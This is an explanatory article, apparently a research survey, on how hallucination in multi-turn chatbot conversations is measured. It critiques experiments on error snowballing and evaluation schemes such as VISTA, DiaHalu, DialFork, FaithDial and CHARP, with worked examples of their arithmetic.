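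To see how common such cases are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's answers in WildChat conversations. It flagged 27, or 3.7%, for repeating a false fact from an earlier answer. They then replaced the earlier answers in those conversations with unrelated Wikipedia text of the same length and regenerated the flagged answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new answers.

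Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of the answers, not the length of the text, causes the problem. But the result was close to guaranteed, because removing the earlier answers left GPT-5.2 with no false claims of its own to repeat, and the judge counted only repeated ones. Any new false claims would have gone uncounted. The 3.7% is a useful estimate of how often GPT-5.2 repeats its own false claims, but the drop to zero doesn't show that its overall hallucination rate would fall.

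### Replacing every answer with "Acknowledged"

Larger experiments mostly use tasks that a program can score. Many borrow a setting from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which splits a complete instruction into pieces, or shards, and has a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A model that is given the melting rate last may already have answered "3 hours". The correct answer is 5 hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

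Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that scores were on average 39% lower when models received the shards one at a time over several turns than when they received the complete instruction. Splitting the text did little harm by itself, since models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the shards in one list. The researchers attributed part of the loss to models answering too early and then relying on those answers.

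One of their side experiments gives a rough idea of how much the history matters. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the shards in one list and 59.1 when it received them one at a time. It scored 76.6 when the user ended the one-at-a-time conversation by restating every shard. The final message contains everything GPT-4o needs in both the single-list and restated versions, so the 14-point gap between them must come from the earlier conversation. The gap is 18 points for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The earlier conversation includes the model's premature answers, but also the user's scattered messages.

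In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of a model's earlier answers on its final one. They recorded sharded conversations, in which the user gives the task in pieces over several messages, with five models. They then kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant answer before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041).

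That is a small gain, and it hides large differences in both directions. Scores rose by .223 on tasks where the model writes requests to other programs, but fell by .133 on coding, perhaps because earlier drafts contain usable code. DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 on average across tasks, while the other four models gained. The pass-or-fail tasks show the same mixture:

| Original result | Conversations | Result changed after replacement |
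|---|---|---|
| Failed | 595 | 303 now passed (50.9%) |
| Passed | 1,329 | 195 now failed (14.7%) |

Half of all failures (303) became passes, but 195 passes became failures. There were more than twice as many passes as failures to begin with, so losing a small share of them offset much of the gain. The overall pass rate rose by (303 − 195) / 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points.

Shorter text is unlikely to explain the gain. On a subset of 264 conversations, Li, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original answer. The single word raised scores by .069 and the long version by .068. (Both exceed .027 because the subset has a different mix of conversations.) The comparison is imperfect because models process text in tokens, which don't correspond exactly to words, and because a long run of "Acknowledged" is unusual in a chat.

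Chance is harder to rule out, because a conversation that failed once might pass on an unchanged rerun, even at the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. Li, Li and colleagues therefore took 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, and compared edited reruns with unedited ones. The edited reruns scored .358 higher with the short replacement and .367 higher with the long one. So the benefit is real for these conversations, but the researchers had chosen ones in which the sharded version had done worse than the complete instruction. The average benefit over all conversations is less than a tenth as large.

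Replaying a conversation also keeps the user's messages the same even when the model's answers change. One WildChat user asked for references and then complained that the second one wasn't working. If the list of references is replaced with "Acknowledged", the complaint no longer refers to anything. Scripted questions caused the same problem in QuAC. Shards are less affected because most of them just state a fact. But a real user who received a question instead of a premature answer might have supplied the missing fact at once, and one who received a wrong answer might have objected. The .027 does not include those effects of the earlier answers.

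Like F1, the .027 measures success, not hallucination. A malformed request to another program counts as a failure even if the model stated nothing false, and a program that passes its tests can come with an explanation full of errors. The tasks with the largest gain and the largest loss were both of this kind. The maths problems come closer to measuring hallucination, since a wrong total is a false statement, but the average effect on them was small.

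### Editing one answer at a time

Replacing all the earlier answers at once can't show which ones mattered. Li, Li and colleagues also changed a single earlier answer to "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and had the model rewrite all its later answers in response to the recorded user messages. They did this for each earlier answer in turn, in 237 conversations where the model had done well with the complete instruction and worse with shards. At least one edit improved the final score in 151 of these conversations (63.7%).

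This figure is easy to over-read. The researchers tried about six edits per conversation, and one success was enough. If each edit independently had a 15% chance of producing a better result, for whatever reason, then

1 − 0.85^6 = 62%

of conversations would contain a helpful one. The results for individual edits are more modest. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of edits helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% hurt. Even that balance is partly a product of the selection, because every pass-or-fail conversation in the sample had failed already and couldn't get worse.

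Chance also affects these results. When the researchers took the strongest edit from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. They again compared edited with unedited reruns for the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 tied. The average gain was .085, compared with .148 for the full set of 237 when measured from the original recorded scores. The edits still had an advantage after allowing for chance, but the difference between the two averages isn't a clean estimate of its effect because they come from different samples.

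The distance between an edited answer and the final message had almost no correlation with the size of the effect (−.005), so the helpful edits weren't concentrated near the end of the conversation. A chatbot that dropped its oldest answers would therefore discard harmful and useful ones more or less at random.

### Planting errors

All these experiments remove something, but the opposite approach is to add errors and see whether more follow. The idea goes back at least to *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which studied it within a single answer. In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave the false justification that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked in a new session, it answered that 13 was not a factor. Zhang and colleagues use the term hallucination snowballing for cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then produces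 further false statements to support it.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, then asked each model to check its own false supporting claims in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Like deleting the history, starting a new session removes the answer that the claim was meant to justify. However, every claim in the check was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well regardless of what it knew.

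Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, extended the idea to long conversations, with a task simple enough to control completely. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a number. Each message then names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier replies themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. They scored only the step from one total to the next, so a wrong total didn't automatically make the following answer wrong. This separates two reasons for decline:

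effect of length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 with no planted errors

self-conditioning = accuracy at turn 100 with no planted errors − accuracy at turn 100 with planted errors

Both the length of the history and the errors in it reduced accuracy. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because models are trained to predict likely text, a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

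Of these designs, this one provides the strongest evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers set the error rate and performance worsened as they raised it. Its weakness is that addition mistakes are very different from invented facts about a novel.

Sinha and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models were an exception in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning before answering. In this mode, they stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training rewards getting the task right over continuing a pattern, or because the system discards the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each time.

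That protection doesn't extend to every conversation. Qwen3-4B was in thinking mode when it carried the two novels into the abstract, and GPT-5.2 was also using reasoning when it repeated its false facts. When instructions were given in pieces, the performance of the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested dropped about as much as that of the others. One likely difference is that the running-total prompt includes the dictionary, so a model can check every step, whereas nothing in the conversation about child narrators showed that the two novels have adult narrators.

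## VISTA, DiaHalu and DialFork: three ways to score a whole conversation

A conversation can go wrong even if every statement in it is true. For example, an assistant might ignore the user's question, or confirm an appointment before asking for the date. Three research projects count different kinds of failure. VISTA checks whether claims have support. DiaHalu also counts replies that make no sense in context. DialFork checks whether the assistant followed the steps its job requires, regardless of whether its statements are true.

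### How VISTA works

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, describe a pipeline for assistants that answer from a retrieved document. It goes through the assistant's turns in order, and a language model does the work at each of the first three steps:

1. Split the turn into atomic claims, using the earlier dialogue to work out what words like "it" refer to. The model must also list what a sentence takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" gives two claims, one about embroidery and one about what the speaker didn't know.
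2. Compare each claim with the document for that turn and with a record of claims from earlier turns, then label it verified or unverifiable.
3. Sort the unverifiable claims into the four categories below.
4. Add the verified and out-of-scope claims to the record, which the model will use to check the next turn.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | An opinion, preference or personal experience | The assistant's favourite painter is Monet |
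| Contradicted | The document or an earlier verified claim conflicts with it | A science park is indoors, when the document describes it as outdoors |
| Lacking evidence | A factual claim that the sources don't settle | The Cleveland Guardians are Ohio's only baseball team, when the document mentions no other Ohio team |
| Abstention | A refusal or an admission of not knowing | The assistant doesn't know how many dog breeds there are |

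Finally, the pipeline combines the labels into a "VISTA Score" that reflects the mix of categories and the dialogue's consistency. Lewis and colleagues give no formula, so two teams could get different scores from identical labels. Their main tests use a simpler, strict rule that fails a turn if any of its claims is not verified. An opinion or an "I don't know" therefore fails a turn, just as an invented fact does.

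The choice of rule matters a great deal. Lewis and colleagues had people label 888 claims from 140 conversations. They found support for 418, and labelled 213 as lacking evidence, 227 as out of scope, 22 as abstentions and 8 as contradicted. Three different rates follow from those labels:

contradicted claims only: 8 / 888 = 0.9%

contradicted or lacking evidence: 221 / 888 = 24.9%

everything not verified: 470 / 888 = 52.9%

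The middle figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, since it covers factual statements without support and leaves out opinions and abstentions. (None of the three is a natural rate, because the researchers deliberately included extra conversations with abstentions and contradictions.)

### Tests against FActScore and a plain judge

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with two simpler methods. The first, FActScore (2023), also splits text into claims and checks each one against a trusted source, but it doesn't use the rest of the conversation. The second, a plain judge, is a model given a single prompt with the conversation, the document and the reply, and told to decide whether the reply contains anything the document doesn't support.

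They ran all three methods on four datasets with existing human labels. AIS ("Attribution to Identified Sources") has labels for whether a reply can be attributed to its source document. BEGIN has replies by two older models, GPT-2 and T5, with human ratings of whether the document entails the reply, the document contradicts it, or the reply is a hallucination. FaithDial has faithfulness labels for every assistant turn. FADE covers wrong names and relations in GPT-2's replies. The test sets had 500 turns each from AIS and BEGIN, 2,229 from FaithDial and 639 from FADE.

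The table gives the percentage of turns that each method correctly classified as verifiable or unverifiable, for three of the eight models used to run the methods.

| Model doing the checking | Method | AIS | BEGIN | FaithDial | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | VISTA | 60.2 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 63.4 |
| | FActScore | 59.2 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 59.9 |
| | Plain judge | 57.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | VISTA | 59.6 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 65.3 |
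| | FActScore | 58.8 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 57.8 |
| | Plain judge | 53.2 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | VISTA | 62.4 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 65.1 |
| | FActScore | 56.0 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| | Plain judge | 55.8 | 79.0 | 72.9 | 62.3 |

VISTA came first in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions, both shown in the table, were on BEGIN and FaithDial, where Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better as a plain judge. No method reached 65% on AIS, and VISTA's small lead there with GPT-5 could be chance.

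Some of the low scores are probably due to errors in the datasets' labels. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 turns from the four datasets and disagreed with the original label on 60 of them (26%). In 52 of those 60, they found something unverifiable in a turn originally labelled as acceptable. If the students were right, a perfect scorer would match only 74% of the original labels on these turns.

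VISTA with GPT-5 matched the students' labels on 92.5% of turns, but calling every turn unverifiable would have scored 83.3%, and VISTA with Llama 3.1 70B scored below that. On the harder task of sorting each claim into one of five categories, VISTA with GPT-5 was right for 81.5% of claims, while always answering "verified" would have scored 47%. The students' labels may also favour VISTA somewhat, because the students started from a list of claims that DeepSeek-V3 had extracted, and VISTA works in a similar way.

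To see where the advantage comes from, Lewis and colleagues removed parts of the pipeline and reran it on FaithDial with DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VISTA | 81.7% |
| Without the record of earlier claims | 81.7% |
| Without the dialogue when splitting claims | 77.2% |
| Without worked examples in the prompts | 70.2% |

The worked examples in VISTA's prompt matter most, and the plain judge's prompt had none, so part of VISTA's lead over the judge is unrelated to how it handles conversations. The record of earlier claims, which makes VISTA a method for whole conversations, made no measurable difference here.

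### If a false claim gets into the record

VISTA keeps the record so that it can verify claims the current turn's document doesn't cover. In one FaithDial conversation, the assistant compares Elvis Presley, the king of rock and roll, with Michael Jackson, the king of pop, but the document for that turn covers only Jackson. VISTA can still verify the claim about Elvis because the assistant had mentioned his title earlier and the claim was in the record.

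The record can also preserve the checking model's mistakes. Suppose the lighthouse leaflet doesn't give the tower's height, the assistant says it is 40 metres, and the checking model wrongly marks this as verified. The claim enters the record. When the assistant repeats it three turns later, the record supports it, so VISTA verifies it again. If the assistant then corrects itself and says 30 metres, the correction conflicts with the record. A single checking mistake can hide every repetition of a false claim, so the measured hallucination rate would be too low in conversations where an early error carries forward.

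If the leaflet does give the height, the checker might catch the repetition. But the verification prompt has no rule for cases where the record and the document disagree. Liu and colleagues want every test to specify this kind of conflict policy.

Mistakes like this wouldn't be rare. Lewis and colleagues publish how each model labelled the 888 claims, and a false claim gets into the record if the model marks it as either verified or out of scope. Of the 213 claims that people had labelled as lacking evidence, GPT-5 would have let in 61, DeepSeek-V3 66, Llama 3.1 70B 130 and Mistral 7B 197. Some of those claims may be true, since "lacking evidence" only means the sources don't settle them, but once in the record they all count as evidence.

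Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that early errors can spread through the pipeline, but they don't measure how often this happens. The FaithDial result suggests that the net effect is small when each turn comes with its own document. It would probably be larger in long conversations with few documents, where the record would be most useful. A safer design would add a factual claim to the record only if a document supports it directly, and keep opinions in a separate list for checking consistency.

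The record is also a poor substitute for the conversation. In a separate test, five models looked for replies that contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. VISTA with GPT-5 found only 15% of the contradictions. One reason is that claims lose their context on their own. Two claims that put the assistant's brother in different places, for example, could be about two brothers. When Lewis and colleagues added the full dialogue to the checking prompts, GPT-5 found 86%, about the same as the plain judge (87%). The record did help the weaker models in this test. Removing it from the full-dialogue version cut DeepSeek-V3's F1 from 72.7 to 50.0, but GPT-5's only from 86.1 to 85.1.

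VISTA recognises abstentions more reliably. With DeepSeek-V3, it correctly classified 90.6% of 500 replies, half of which were refusals or admissions of not knowing. Some of its misses came from the step that splits replies into claims. In one, an assistant refused to hand over people's social media passwords and explained why. The model extracted nine claims, most about privacy and passwords, but left out the refusal.

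### DiaHalu counts incoherence and irrelevance

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DiaHalu*, use a much broader definition. They had two copies of the same model, either ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, talk to each other, rewrote unnatural lines by hand and had the models continue. Annotators then labelled 1,103 dialogues, which average about seven rounds each and cover general knowledge, practical tasks, small talk and maths problems. They used five categories:

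| Category | What it covers | Possible without a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | Claims that conflict with the facts, or things that don't exist | No |
| Incoherence | A speaker contradicting himself or the other speaker, and replies that don't fit the context | Yes |
| Irrelevance | Replies that are off topic or misread the question | Yes |
| Overreliance | Serious replies to something false or unanswerable | Sometimes |
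| Reasoning error | Any error in a dialogue about a reasoning problem | Rarely |

The definition of incoherence includes "factual and relevant nonsense", so a reply can be true and on topic and still count as incoherent. A reply can also be irrelevant without saying anything false. In the earlier example, the reply answered a question about a dog with the lighthouse's date. VISTA would pass that reply because the date is in the leaflet, but an annotator following Chen and colleagues' definitions would mark it as a hallucination.

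This changes what a hallucination rate means, and it can change which model looks better. Take two hypothetical models with 100 dialogues each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with a false or unsupported statement | 12 | 4 |
| Dialogues with only incoherent or irrelevant replies | 3 | 14 |
| Rate counting only false or unsupported statements | 12% | 4% |
| Rate counting all of them | 15% | 18% |

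Model B could be a system that recites its documents whatever the user asks. It looks three times as good as model A on the narrow rate and slightly worse on the broad rate. The broad rate is better at detecting a model whose replies no longer address the conversation. But someone who reads that 18% of a model's dialogues contain hallucinations will probably assume that it often makes things up, when most of those dialogues contain no false statements. Reporting the categories separately avoids both problems.

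The definitions also sometimes conflict. A contradiction between two speakers counts as incoherence if both are making statements. Read literally, this definition would penalise an assistant for correcting a user's false statement, but going along with the statement would count as overreliance. The annotators agreed very well (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they presumably settled such cases sensibly, but another team working from the written definitions might not.

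Chen and colleagues also looked for snowballing. Within dialogues that contained hallucinations, they compared three groups of rounds: those with hallucinations in both the current round and an earlier one, only in an earlier one, or only in the current one. The first group was the largest and grew fastest as the dialogues went on, which they take as confirmation that hallucinations lead to more hallucinations. This is weak evidence, because later rounds have more rounds before them in which an error could have occurred, so the first group would tend to grow even if errors had no effect on each other. The experiments that edit or plant earlier answers test this much better.

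### Testing a detector and testing a model

DiaHalu is mainly used to test detectors. The dialogues are fixed, and the model under test reads each one and decides whether it contains a hallucination. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged dialogues that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated dialogues that the model flags). GPT-4 was the only detector to score above 50. ChatGPT-3.5 labelled most dialogues as free of hallucinations, which suggests it is bad at spotting them but doesn't show how often it produces them.

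The same detectors had particular trouble with the categories that go beyond factual errors. Chen and colleagues scored three models on whether they also named the right category:

| F1 by category | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 55.7 | 45.4 | 9.7 |
| Non-factual | 29.4 | 19.0 | 1.2 |
| Incoherence | 25.0 | 30.5 | 4.3 |
| Irrelevance | 5.7 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
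| Overreliance | 4.7 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

These models are now old, and current ones may do much better. But a judge that detects factual errors well may still miss irrelevance, so a team automating DiaHalu's broad definition should test its judge on irrelevance separately.

*HalluDial* (2024) is another detector benchmark, in which the judge must locate and explain hallucinations as well as detect them. *HalluDial* also uses its data to build a specialised judge called HalluJudge. In a generation benchmark, by contrast, the models under test write the answers and a fixed judge labels them. Only this kind of benchmark produces a hallucination rate for a model.

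The share of hallucinated dialogues in a detector benchmark doesn't measure how often models hallucinate, because the people who build the benchmark influence that share. For example, Chen and colleagues started with about 4,000 dialogues and removed many that resembled each other, partly to balance the hallucinated and clean ones.

The two kinds of test are connected, though, because a judge's mistakes feed into every rate it produces:

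measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

On the 888 labelled claims, VISTA with GPT-5 caught 87% of the claims that people hadn't verified and wrongly flagged 8% of those they had. Suppose it made mistakes at the same rates on a very reliable assistant, with only 5% of claims unverified. It would report

0.87 × 5% + 0.08 × 95% = 12%

More than half of that 12% would be false alarms. A judge that looks accurate on a benchmark full of errors can therefore greatly overstate the rate for a good model.

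### DialFork and broken procedures

An assistant can also fail by doing the wrong thing at the wrong time. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this procedural hallucination. They describe an assistant's job as a set of steps, the actions it can take, a rule for choosing the next step and a goal. A conversation that keeps to all of these is "conformant". They then define four ways to depart from it, which they illustrate with a user called Mark who wants to book an apartment viewing:

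| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow identity corruption | The assistant follows the procedure for a different task | It asks for Mark's budget and starts an apartment search |
| Step selection policy corruption | It skips, repeats, reorders or randomises steps, or loops between them | It announces that the viewing is booked before asking which apartment |
| Goal replacement | It pursues a different goal | It suggests co-living instead |
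| Conflicting system constraints | It keeps the goal but adds a rule that gets in the way | It asks Mark to confirm that his name is Mark |

Three of these examples contain no false statement, so a claim checker would not flag them. The exception is the premature booking, which skips a step and also makes a false statement by announcing a viewing that nobody has arranged. The two kinds of failure therefore overlap more than the definition suggests.

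To create the dialogues, Burdisso and colleagues started from STAR, a dataset with flowcharts for 24 tasks such as booking a hotel or reporting bank fraud. One model, Gemma 4 31B, played both the user and the assistant. The researchers first generated a conformant dialogue. They then ran it again with the same random seed, which reproduces the opening almost word for word, and at a chosen point told the assistant to start misbehaving in one of the four ways. With T assistant turns in the original, the four fork points are

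t(k) = 1 + round((k − 1) × T / 4), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

In a dialogue with eight assistant turns, the forks begin at the first, third, fifth and seventh. Each conformant dialogue has 16 forked versions, one for each type at each point, and there are 2,134 conformant dialogues:

2,134 × (1 + 4 × 4) = 36,278 dialogues

In DialFork, 94% of the dialogues break procedure because the researchers told the assistant to break it. DialFork tests metrics and detectors. It doesn't rank chatbots or estimate how often they break procedure.

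The forks do seem to go wrong as intended. Thirty volunteers rated how well 428 of the conversations followed their procedures, without yet knowing how the researchers had made them. Conformant dialogues averaged 94 out of 100. Dialogues that forked at the first point averaged 14, and those at the last point averaged 58. Both averages leave out the conflicting-constraints type, in which the assistant still follows the original workflow. When told which misbehaviour to look for, the volunteers confirmed it in 91% of forks, compared with 8% of conformant dialogues, which the researchers had paired with a made-up instruction. In 77% of cases, they placed the start of the misbehaviour within one turn of the fork.

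That validates the labels, but real assistants may drift in subtler ways than a model that has just been told to misbehave. Each fork also contains only one type of failure.

### FlowKL and FlowScore

Burdisso and colleagues propose two metrics based on encoders, which turn each message into a list of numbers so that similar messages get similar numbers.

FlowKL compares sets of dialogues, for example last month's customer calls with this month's. It groups the messages in the conformant dialogues by what they do, such as asking for a date, and calculates how often each group follows each other group. A dialogue then gets a score from the probabilities p of its m transitions:

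flow likelihood = (p1 × p2 × ... × pm)^(1/m)

Transitions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of 0.87. If the last one is instead a rare move with a probability of 0.1, the score drops to 0.42. FlowKL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution of these scores in one set differs from the distribution in the other. Oddly, the product includes only transitions that occur somewhere in the conformant dialogues, so a move that never occurs in them is left out instead of lowering the score.

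FlowScore compares two individual dialogues. For each message in one, it finds the most similar message in the other:

P = average best similarity for the messages in the first dialogue

R = average best similarity for the messages in the second dialogue

FlowScore = 1 − 2PR / (P + R)

A FlowScore of 0 means that every message has a perfect match.

Earlier forks should be further from the conformant original, so a good metric should rank the four fork points correctly. Burdisso and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking. With four items, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking gives 0.67.

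For sets of dialogues, FlowKL averaged 0.88, compared with 0.91 and 0.88 for two existing metrics, FBD and PRD. The differences were not statistically significant. FlowKL did best on the forks with corrupted step selection, at 0.90 compared with 0.79 and 0.76. It also produces a flowchart that people can inspect.

For individual dialogues, the results depend on the encoder, so the table gives the range over the seven they tried:

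| Method | Average τ |
|---|---|
| FlowScore | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Comparing the average of each dialogue's messages | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Comparing each dialogue as a single text | 0.52 to 0.75 |
| Counting identical opening messages | 0.68 |
| Comparing the number of messages | 0.13 |

FlowScore performed best with every encoder. Burdisso and colleagues conclude that similarity of content can't stand in for similarity of procedure. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because FlowScore is built from similarities in content. As they acknowledge, it also ignores the order of messages in its current form. A completely shuffled dialogue therefore has a FlowScore distance of 0 from the original, which is strange for a measure of procedure.

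The way the researchers built the forks also helps FlowScore. A later fork shares more of its opening with the original, and each shared message matches almost perfectly. Counting the shared messages alone gives only 0.68, so FlowScore also detects something else. But real conversations have no conformant counterpart with the same opening, so FlowScore may do worse on them.

Finding the exact turn where a dialogue goes wrong is harder still. Five open-weight language models that read complete dialogues without the flowchart were off by 4.5 to 6.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for always guessing the first turn. With the flowchart, the models' error fell to 1.8 to 2.6 turns, but they raised false alarms on 17% to 82% of conformant dialogues. Simple statistical detectors trained on other conformant dialogues were off by about 2 turns, with false alarms on 12% to 16%, and could run during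 the conversation.

### One conversation scored three ways

Suppose a visitor wants to book a lighthouse tour. The leaflet gives the lighthouse's date, the ticket price and the ban on dogs. The assistant is supposed to ask for a name, ask for a day, offer to check for space and then make the booking. She first asks for a tour, then gives her name and asks about her dog. Next she picks Saturday and asks how many steps the lighthouse has. Finally, she accepts the offer to check for space.

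| Assistant's reply | VISTA | DiaHalu's categories | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What name should I use for the booking?" | No claims | Clean | Followed |
| "The lighthouse dates from 1874. Which day would suit you?" | Verified | Irrelevance | Followed |
| "There are 112 steps. Shall I check for space on Saturday?" | Lacking evidence | Clean, if the number is right | Followed |
| "Tickets cost £6. Would you like to join our mailing list?" | Verified | Clean or irrelevance | Goal replacement |

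VISTA flags only the 112 steps, which the leaflet doesn't mention. That is one of three claims (33%) or one of four replies (25%). Under DiaHalu's definitions, the whole dialogue counts as hallucinated because the assistant ignored the question about the dog. The number of steps doesn't count as a hallucination if it is true. A DialFork detector should flag nothing until the fourth reply, when the assistant abandons the booking.

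To use FlowScore, one also needs a conformant version of the dialogue, in which the assistant answers the question about the dog and completes the booking. Leaving out the visitor's messages for simplicity, say that the four replies have best similarities of 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4 with their counterparts, in both directions. Then

P = R = (1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.8

FlowScore = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

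Three quarters of that distance comes from the mailing list. The rest comes from the reply about 1874, which followed the procedure and differs only in content. If the assistant had offered the mailing list first and asked for the visitor's name last, the score would still be 0.2.

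## FaithDial and CHARP: low hallucination scores from ignoring the conversation

A system that recites its source document regardless of what the user asks will rarely make an unsupported statement. Models trained on FaithDial, a dataset meant to stop dialogue systems from hallucinating, came close to doing this. Their measured hallucination rate fell to 0.3%, but on a later test called CHARP, they usually failed to answer properly when the document contained anything irrelevant.

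### How FaithDial removed hallucinations

In document-grounded dialogue, a model receives a conversation and a short text and must reply to the user's latest message using only that text. Wizard of Wikipedia, a prominent dataset for this task, consists of conversations between two people, a "seeker" who wants to learn about a topic and a "wizard" who replies with the help of a Wikipedia passage, typically a single sentence.

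The wizards often ignored the passage and chatted about themselves, so a model trained on their replies would learn to invent personal details. For example, when a seeker who was afraid of sharks asked "Do you surf?", the wizard claimed to love it, although the passage only defined surfing. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) found hallucinations in 71.4% of the wizards' replies.

Dziri and colleagues therefore had workers edit the wizard's replies in 5,649 of the conversations. The workers replaced whatever the passage didn't support with something it did. If the passage couldn't answer the question, the wizard had to admit this and still present the passage in an engaging way. In the new reply about surfing, the wizard explains that a bot can't surf, then describes what a surfer does. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies, as well as 28.1% of the seeker's messages,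 mostly because these no longer fitted. When other workers checked 500 of the new replies, they judged 94.4% of them faithful.

The rule about admitting ignorance is sensible, but it produces many examples in which a good reply paraphrases the passage without answering the question. In a sample of 45 dialogues, about half contained questions whose answers weren't in the passage, and roughly a third of the wizard's replies in those dialogues were paraphrases of this kind.

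### A critic without the conversation

To measure hallucination automatically, Dziri and colleagues trained a "critic", a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. It learned from about 14,000 hallucinated replies and 20,000 faithful ones. Write K for the passage, H for the history and r for the reply. The dialogue model and the critic then have different inputs:

r = M(K, H)

verdict = C(K, r)

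The critic's score is the percentage of replies that it flags as hallucinated. The critic doesn't use the dialogue history H because Dziri and colleagues define a reply as faithful if some part of the knowledge K entails it. Their definition lists H among its terms, but the entailment condition doesn't include it.

Human judges also assessed 200 replies from each of several versions of T5, a Google language model. They first decided whether each reply contained a hallucination. They then rated each faithful reply from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness, meaning how helpful it was and how coherent it was with the previous message.

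| Version of T5 | Flagged by the critic | Hallucinated, according to people | Cooperativeness of faithful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% | 2.97 |
| Same, with control codes | 45.2% | 44.2% | 1.97 |
| Trained on FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% | 3.63 |
| Same, with control codes | 5.7% | 20.8% | 2.55 |
| Trained on FaithDial to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones | 1.4% | 19.9% | 3.79 |

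Human evaluators found that training on FaithDial cut hallucinations by more than half and made the faithful replies more cooperative. But the critic's scores greatly overstated the improvement. The critic flagged 1.4% of the best version's replies as hallucinated, while the evaluators found hallucinations in about one in five.

The control codes push the model towards replies that the passage entails and that share words with it. With both kinds of training data, they reduced the hallucinations that people found but also cut cooperativeness by a full point or more. Anyone who looked only at hallucination would have preferred the versions with the codes.

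### From 0.3% to 0.0%

In 2023, Daheim and colleagues trained a newer version of T5 on FaithDial and got a critic score of 0.3%. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, reproduced this figure with three models. The critic flags 0.4% of FaithDial's own human-written replies, so the models scored slightly better than the replies they were trained on.

That should have raised suspicions, since people had found hallucinations in 5.6% of the rewritten replies they checked. If that sample is typical, the critic misses more than nine in ten of the replies that contain hallucinations. This is likely in part because all rewritten replies in its training data were labeled faithful, including any that still contained errors.

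Ghaddar and colleagues then tested GODEL-base, a small dialogue model trained on FaithDial, with less and less of each conversation's history. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts.

| History given to the model | Flagged by the critic | Similarity to the passage | Similarity to the human-written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.3% | 80.5 | 70.2 |
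| Last two turns | 0.3% | 80.6 | 69.9 |
| Last turn | 0.3% | 81.1 | 69.4 |
| None | 0.0% | 82.1 | 66.6 |

The model got a perfect score when it was given no history. FaithDial counts the user's latest message as part of the history, so the model presumably saw only the passage and couldn't know what the user had asked. Its replies moved closer to the passage, and the critic gave them better scores as a result.

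The table doesn't quite establish Ghaddar and colleagues' conclusion that the model ignores the conversation. Removing the history did lower similarity to the human-written replies, though only by 3.6 points. The older messages may also make little difference because FaithDial's questions seldom depend on them, in which case a model that took the whole conversation into account would get similar results. Separating these explanations requires questions that a model can't answer properly without the history.

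### The baker's sister and other hard questions

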